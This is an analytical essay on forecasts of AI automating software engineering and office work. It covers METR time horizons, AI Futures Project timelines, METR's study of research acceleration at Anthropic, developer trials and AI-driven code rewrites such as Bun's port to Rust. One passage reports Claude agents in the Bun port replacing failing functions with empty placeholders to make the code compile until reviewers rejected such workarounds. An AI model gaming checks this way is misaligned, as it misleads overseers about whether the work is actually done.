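An AI with a 40-hour horizon may still be unable to do an experienced employee's week of work. METR's contractors knew nothing about a project before they started, much like new hires. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio holds for longer tasks, 40 hours on the benchmark corresponds to two to eight hours of work for someone who knows the code.

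OpenAI's internal data fall at the low end of that range. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, or one doubling every five months. Two data points for each month are very few for fitting a curve, but the result suggests that much of the gap between the benchmark and real work comes from whose completion times METR uses to measure task length.

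Naam finds a much larger gap at 80% success. He puts the horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times longer. He also argues that the gap is growing. The curves fitted to OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since their 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. The agents got much better at sometimes completing long tasks, but hardly better at reliably completing short ones. The 80% figure is more relevant for work that nobody will check, and it gives much later dates.

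METR's tasks are also less messy than most work, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But AI was improving about as fast on messier tasks as on less messy ones, which suggests that messiness is more likely to delay its progress than to stop it.

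The November update added tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal notes that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time for judgment.

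METR's nine benchmarks provide no starting point for estimating when AI will match people in most occupations. METR acknowledges that they leave out most of the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that are inexpensive to run and score, and these are the easiest tasks to train AI on. Computer use was the only domain with a very short time horizon, so METR couldn't tell whether other domains that start far behind will catch up or stall.

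## The forecast of an AI that replaces software engineers

Forecasters have more measurements for software than for any other kind of work, and the AI Futures Project has used them to estimate when AI could replace programmers. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human programmers. This is replacement parity, but only for the programming involved in building AI. A bank with 30-year-old systems might reach replacement parity much later.

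The group revised its dates four times between April 2025 and November 2026, first to later dates and then three times to earlier ones. The first revision came mostly from a change in the group's model, while the shift to earlier dates came more from new evidence.

### From *AI 2027* to the later dates of December 2025

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The authors' median forecasts were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and other team members' were as late as the early 2030s, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten. The co-author suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

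In 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecast for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, but he added time to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet.

His caution was justified, because in December 2025 the group replaced the model and its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* accurately reported the revision as a delay and quoted Kokotajlo saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, but readers could easily have missed that most of the delay came from changes to the model.

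Two months later Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Growth in METR's time horizons was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether the data were compared with the curve published with the scenario, which contained an error, or with the intended one.

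AI was speeding up software research far less than predicted. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of the prediction. The shortfall was partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
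|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, median in early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| Median in April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| Median in August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| 10–90% range in August 2026 | January 2027 – April 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 | January 2027 – January 2050 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. METR had re-measured its time horizons with more tasks, and new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which alone cuts the remaining wait by more than a quarter.

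He also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced this to one year. Reaching tasks a third as long takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which saves about six months at his new pace. So roughly a third of his move from late 2029 to mid-2028 came from his revised judgment of what an Automated Coder must be able to do.

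By August, Kokotajlo had two new methods of estimating the date, and their results agreed with the old one's, which made him slightly more confident. He moved the date one month earlier because real-world progress was at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would lead to the Automated Coder in mid-2027 if it continued. Lifland set his date later than the model's, again to allow for unknown mistakes and also because good training data might run short. Brendan Halstead, publishing his first forecast, thought the model's 70% chance by January 2030 was too confident and reduced it to 60%.

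The three forecasters disagreed much less about how early the Automated Coder could arrive than about how late. The dates by which they gave it a 10% chance of arriving all fell in the first half of 2027, but their 90% dates were spread over 40 years. Lifland, whose median was 2030, gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2070.

The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some authors had assumed that governments wouldn't. Comparisons with the earlier dates are therefore slightly inexact.

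### Three ways to anchor the date

The model projects the growth of "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. To turn this projection into a date, the forecasters must decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses three measures to set that level.

The group originally based its forecast only on the time horizon. METR can measure it with some objectivity, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to replacing a company's engineers, and possibly no finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will come faster than the last, and small differences in that assumption can change the forecast date by years.

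A second measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the software engineers at AI companies. All three authors prefer to anchor their forecasts on uplift because they can at least estimate what value would make the engineers dispensable. They can't measure today's value well, though, because it has to come from controlled trials, which struggle to recruit people who dislike working without AI, or from asking engineers how much faster they think AI makes them.

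The third is the leading AI company's revenue. Companies count their revenue carefully, but it is only indirectly related to how well AI can program. It also grows when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers, or when its margins change. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The authors expect growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At those rates, a tenfold error in estimating the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder would shift the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

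Revenue may also be a misleading guide. Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published in May, that Anthropic was driving the acceleration in revenue, and that Anthropic's growth might slow to the industry's rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same answer. Their agreement is some evidence for that answer, because he guessed the inputs before calculating the results. But he guessed all the inputs himself, the three methods share the rest of the model, and the authors concede that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

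### The uplift calculation

The group also published a simple version of the uplift method that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 2 means that AI makes engineers twice as fast, and an uplift of 1 means that it makes no difference. The quantity that grows is therefore uplift minus 1, the *gain* from AI, and the simple model assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

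Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

| Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
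| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

The target uplift has little effect on the date, since using the full model's value of 32 adds less than four months. Present uplift matters more, especially when it is close to 1, because the gain is the uplift minus 1, so small differences in uplift change it by a large factor. An engineer would barely notice the difference between uplifts of 1.04 and 1.2, the two ends of the range from METR's developer trial, but the gain is five times larger at 1.2, which makes the date almost a year earlier. Even 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, gives a date of 2030. If the gain keeps doubling every five months, the Automated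 Coder should arrive fairly soon whatever the present uplift.

The doubling time is therefore the estimate most worth questioning, and there is little evidence for it. Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 1.25 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

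He argues that exaggeration by staff would distort the doubling time only if it had grown. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is the median answer among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean from another survey. If the 2025 figure should have been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the same calculation gives a doubling time of almost five months instead of 3.5.

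A separate survey points to slower growth. Respondents told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, so the gain (the multiplier minus 1) doubled about every seven months. They expected a multiplier of only 2.5 by March 2027. The gain would then double every 20 months, which would delay the Automated Coder until about 2033. These answers don't support the assumption that the gain will keep doubling at the same rate, though people may be bad at foreseeing exponential growth in their own productivity, and an increase in value isn't the same as an increase in speed (the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast).

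Kokotajlo's actual median of November 2027 was six months earlier than the simple formula's date. In the full model, uplift grows faster and faster as AI takes over the last few coding tasks, and AI's help with research makes better AI arrive sooner. In August the second effect was mostly a prediction, though METR was already at Anthropic trying to measure it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

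From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staff surveys and the company's output of code. They also interviewed about 15 important staff members, according to the long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

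The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised its researchers.

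METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI's help with research accounted for around 80% of it. Staff told METR that AI mostly worked as an assistant and seldom made fully autonomous contributions. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

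The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7, and Infobae explains that adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to verify. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster too.

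The redactions are a reason for caution, because a company about to sell shares might want investors to think that its research is accelerating. But METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. The 1.9 figure has a published method and interval, while readers largely have to trust the 80% figure.

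### How the study moved the forecasts

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues converted METR's figures into the speed-up due to AI alone, which their model uses. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, it adds about 0.7, so AI multiplies the pace of progress by roughly 1.7. With the same share, the outer limits of METR's judgment, 1.3 and 3, would become about 1.24 and 2.6.

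Multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and more productive employees don't get more chips. The AI-driven speed-up was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February the help AI gave researchers had been far behind the scenario's predictions.

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace even the best human researchers, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

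An AI that could replace the researchers could presumably replace the programmers too, so the new forecast implies that the Automated Coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027. That is at least two years earlier than Lifland's August median. The METR report was the largest reason for the change.

The higher pace brings the date forward even if the pace never increases again. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of improvement in *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, and projected that AI would reach the milestone before the end of 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. Neither calculation accounts for AI speeding up research further.

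The group's full model does allow for it, which is partly why the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up gave the earliest date, February 2027. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth. In most of the simulations behind the February date, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If its taste was worse, the February date is too early.

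### Tasks that are easy to check

METR warns that its index may exaggerate improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. AI companies can train on such tasks in enormous numbers, so scores could rise quickly while the judgment needed to run a research programme improves much more slowly. Halstead mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, but those tests also used tasks with verifiable answers, so they don't settle whether judgment is improving more slowly than the scores.

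The interviews and surveys at Anthropic partly answer this, because they concern real work. METR found them consistent with a doubling of the pace, but hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence.

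METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers of this kind. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. The essay calls a gain this large very unlikely.

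Lines of code are no better as a direct measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but notes that this almost certainly overstates the true gain. When code takes less effort to write, engineers write code that wouldn't have been worth their time before.

These problems weaken the August uplift calculation, which takes its doubling time from staff surveys, more than METR's figure of 1.9, which comes from test scores. The November forecasts use both kinds of evidence. But the extrapolation from self-reported uplift gave the latest date of all the group's methods, so exaggerated self-reports don't explain why the forecast is as early as 2027.

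METR also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is some evidence against this. It found strong signs of acceleration on three of four public measures and attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Todd dates Epoch AI's faster trend to early 2024, about when METR's comparison period begins, so progress in that period was probably not slow by historical standards. But the finding also illustrates that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing much of the research.

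### A result the model had almost ruled out

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Since that speed-up seems to have happened, the model or the measurement may be wrong. If the model is wrong, it is odd to trust the later predictions of the few simulations that match the speed-up, because they may match it for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion.

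They can answer that the simpler extrapolations don't depend on the full model and still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This is a good answer to doubts about the model, but the dates could still be wrong if the measurements are, because nearly all these methods rely on data from the same company. If the true acceleration were 1.3, at the bottom of METR's range, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.24. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026, so there would be little reason to move the dates.

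Few forecasters had expected a large speed-up so soon. In a study by METR (2025), experts and top amateur forecasters gave median probabilities of only about 20% for a threefold acceleration of AI progress, even if AI outdid human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. Todd wrote in May 2026 that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Todd was extrapolating Anthropic's data to near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

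Mowshowitz gives later dates than the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That suggests a median in 2028. He thinks some people overreacted to the METR report because they had ignored earlier statements from the AI companies. He also warns that when growth is exponential, a small error in the estimated growth rate can shift the forecast date a lot.

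With Kokotajlo's numbers, the August calculation gives an uplift of 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. An uplift still near 2 by that summer would be strong evidence against a five-month doubling time, if uplift can be measured accurately enough.

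## AI in real codebases

Wesney's three constraints on software are integration, security and consistency over long work. Trials with working developers, the people who decide which changes a shared program accepts, and large projects that companies have finished all provide better evidence than benchmark scores, which can't show whether these constraints still hold AI back.

### METR's trials of experienced developers

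From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. Both the developers and the outside experts METR asked had expected AI to save time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). If AI changes the time a task takes by a fraction c, the developer works 1/(1 + c) times as fast, so taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast.

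| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the second trial can't rule out that AI made no difference. But METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers kept some of the best uses of AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

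Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI. The other two are of the avoided kind and take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a speed-up of 2.8 times. If the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial will show no speed-up.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long a task took because they did other work while they waited.

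Nobody knows how much this matters. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analysed the data and found speed-ups from 5% to 25%, depending on the task and the developer. Weights chosen to favour high speed-ups gave an overall speed-up of 20%. But re-weighting can't fully correct for tasks that nobody submitted. The developers' reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it made them faster, because participants in the first trial overestimated how much it would help.

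The AI Futures Project's low starting point for its uplift forecast, a range of 1.04 to 1.2, is therefore probably too low even for late 2025, and it doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

### Passing the tests and passing review

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a study that directly tested whether experienced maintainers would accept AI-written changes that pass automatic tests. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

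The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when their changes had to satisfy a maintainer as well as the tests.

METR adjusted these figures for the maintainers' own inconsistency. It had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

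Some of the rejected changes had passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. These faults are less serious and probably easier to correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

The study gave each model one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer. But the study was lenient in that maintainers ignored the usual requirement to supply new tests, and the human versions of these changes averaged only about 17 lines.

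Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests written to check one particular change may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem.

SWE-bench scores have since come close to 100%, but whether maintainers would now accept nearly all of that code is unknown. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly disappeared when METR included only models that were the best at their release.

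### Bun and GitHub's agent software

In May 2026, AI rewrote Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from Zig into Rust. The program had 535,496 lines, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that mistakes in handling memory kept causing crashes and leaks. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, while Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

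Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from one language to the other. He tried the resulting guide on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, two others looked for errors in the translation, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

Writing the code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. None of it worked at first, and the agents spent the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors (The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600) and then failing tests. The model use would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

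GitHub's project was about as large as Bun's but took roughly nine times as long. GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub migrated the code incrementally, through 128 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), and kept releasing new versions throughout. Bun's agents translated everything at once. Migrating the software while it was still changing may explain some of the difference in speed, though the models, languages and amount of human review may also have mattered.

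GitHub credited "just one engineer" with moving the Copilot runtime to Rust, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other programs. The AI cost about $120,000. No person read all the new code, which would have taken 2,000 hours, or a working year, even at 400 lines an hour.

Both accounts come from companies that sell AI for coding, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But other companies use the resulting software. The database company Prisma launched a service on the new Bun after testing it against failures Prisma had encountered in the old version.

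These projects were unusually well suited to AI. In each case, a working program already defined the correct behavior, so nobody had to find out what users wanted. Bun's tests, which made more than a million individual checks, were written in TypeScript and could be used unchanged on the Rust version. Sumner also knew enough to notice when the process was going wrong. Willison (2026) called his work an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

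Even so, the tests missed 19 known regressions in the new version of Bun, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. In one, Claude left in a placeholder number that cut the file names Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But eight weeks after merging the code, the team still offered the Rust version only as a preview, and checking it had already taken several times as long as the rewrite.

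Integration can therefore be a minor constraint even on a very large project if the tests are good enough. In *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex (2026) also lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and notes that programmers long considered it a classic mistake to rewrite a working product from scratch. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says GitHub wouldn't have had the resources for its rewrite before AI agents. Companies are now choosing more of the projects that AI does best, so success at rewrites is weaker evidence of how well AI does the rest of their engineering.

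### What a 90% share of code measures

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Writing code is only part of engineering. Engineers also decide what to build, investigate failures, review changes and agree on plans with other teams. At Anthropic, they increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

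If writing code takes a fraction f of an engineer's time and AI removes a fraction a of that, the engineer works 1/(1 − fa) times as fast. For example, if writing code takes 30% of the time and AI removes 90% of that, the speed-up is 1/(1 − 0.27), or about 1.4. Removing all of the writing time would raise the speed-up only slightly. Time spent instructing the AI and checking its work would lower it. A programmer commenting on Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* reported that AI wrote over 90% of their code without making them any faster.

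The formula leaves out AI's help with the rest of the job, such as finding the cause of a failure, so the true speed-up may be larger. It also assumes that the engineer does the same work as before, but Sumner says his team would never have attempted the port without AI. The port was about a hundredfold speed-up if it is counted as three engineer-years of work done in 11 days. But the team hadn't considered the port worth three engineer-years, so the team's gain in value was much less than a hundredfold.

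The same filing reported that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The eightfold rise that Anthropic gave for the second quarter may use a different count. METR estimated that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, so the volume of code is nearly useless as a measure of progress, even allowing for limited computing power.

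### Security flaws and machine-checked proofs

AI can write code that looks correct but contains dangerous flaws. In the Bun port, Claude passed a block of memory to another piece of software, then released the memory before that software could use it. The other software would have used the released memory and then released it a second time. Attackers can sometimes exploit errors like these to take over a program. The code compiled, but a second copy of Claude that saw only the proposed change found the error.

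Since then the team has put the code through 11 rounds of AI security review. It also runs automatic tests that feed unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code. These tests had led to about 15 fixes after 100 billion runs. Nobody has published a comparable count for the Zig version, so it's unclear from the port whether Claude writes more flaws than people do. At least one error came from the human-written original, which could write past the end of a list. In Rust, the program stopped with an error instead.

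About 4% of the new code is still in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee correct use of memory. Most of these sections are single lines that connect Bun to libraries in other languages, so the compiler gives the least protection where the new code meets existing systems.

Testing and review can only find flaws, whereas a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of them. Programmers have rarely used such proofs because writing them takes so much expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

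A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, but people do have to check that it proved the statement they care about. For example, Claude proved that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their input is no larger than a set size. The proof doesn't rule out other errors, such as showing a customer's data to the wrong person.

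Security still constrains AI coding in late 2026, but the difficulty is moving from writing safe code to deciding what "safe" means for a particular program and checking for it. This is easier for memory errors, which have precise definitions, than for rules about who may see or change what, which differ between companies and which many companies have never written down.

### Projects that don't divide into tasks

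An AI that can do every task in a project may still be unable to run the project. Second Thoughts argues this by comparing two pieces of software its author helped build. Three people wrote the first version of Google Docs in about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for searching computer logs, took roughly 100 person-years, and the author thinks the habits that worked for Google Docs would often have done harm there.

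At Scalyr, engineers had to review a month of faults and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. When its largest customer left, the company spent months deciding that its real advantage was processing data quickly and cheaply, then years rebuilding the product around that. Each task also taught the engineers something about the system, and many small lessons could eventually change the plan. If a separate agent does each task and then loses its memory, nobody learns those lessons.

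The essay, from late 2025, says that AI won't fully automate software engineering until it can handle 100-person-year projects. Getting there from two-hour tasks takes about 16 doublings in task length. At seven months per doubling, that would take until about 2035. With METR's November 2026 figures, a time horizon of about 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, the date moves up to mid-2030. Second Thoughts would add a few years for AI to go from succeeding half the time to full competence.

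The threshold may be too high for the programming relevant to the Automated Coder forecast. One reader with experience in language-model research replied that projects there typically last three or four months and rarely more than nine, which would make AI companies' work easier to automate than software engineering in general.

Much of the Bun port could be split into separate tasks, so it isn't a clear counterexample to the argument, even though three engineer-years is about 6,000 hours, 150 times METR's 40-hour horizon. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could each take some of them. In the Bun port, the old program had already divided the work into files, and the compiler and the tests then produced lists of errors for the agents to share out.

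Sumner supplied much of the learning from one task to the next. For example, when he told the agents to get every part of the program to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The project needed only one person to notice such patterns, for less than two weeks.

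Staying consistent over long work is therefore no longer much of an obstacle when a project has a plan and a way to check each part, but it still is when the work keeps changing the plan, as at Scalyr. OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, so people would also need to step in often on a long project with no test suite to catch the agents' mistakes.

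Integration probably holds back the most software work in late 2026, because few organisations have anything like Bun's million checks. A bank with 30-year-old systems could ask AI to write tests that record what its programs do today. But someone would still have to work out which behaviours customers rely on and which are mistakes, and the people who knew may have retired.

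## Tests of AI against paid professionals in office work

Some of the earliest forecasts for office work come from company leaders. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. Mint reports that he named accounting, law, marketing and project management, and that he based his forecast mainly on the growth in computing power.

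In August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that AI would match or beat people at nearly all digital work by the end of 2027. According to The Free Press Journal, he excluded work that involves "shaping atoms", such as manufacturing. In September he wrote that AI would beat "all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. His dates have moved later since 2024, although The Free Press Journal describes them as moving closer. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he changed this to the end of 2026 or 2027.

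Musk gave no probability for his August date, but the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance for all white-collar work before 2028 covers much the same event. Suleyman's forecast will be hard to score because he made two claims. He predicted that AI would match people on tasks, and that most work done "sitting down at a computer" would be fully automated, which also requires organisations to choose to use the AI. Whether AI meets the first claim depends on the test. In the month he spoke, the best AI did at least as well as a professional 74% of the time on one test and 4% of the time on another.

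### How GDPval compares AI with experts

The 74% comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks. To choose the tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they took the occupations with the largest total wages, provided at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

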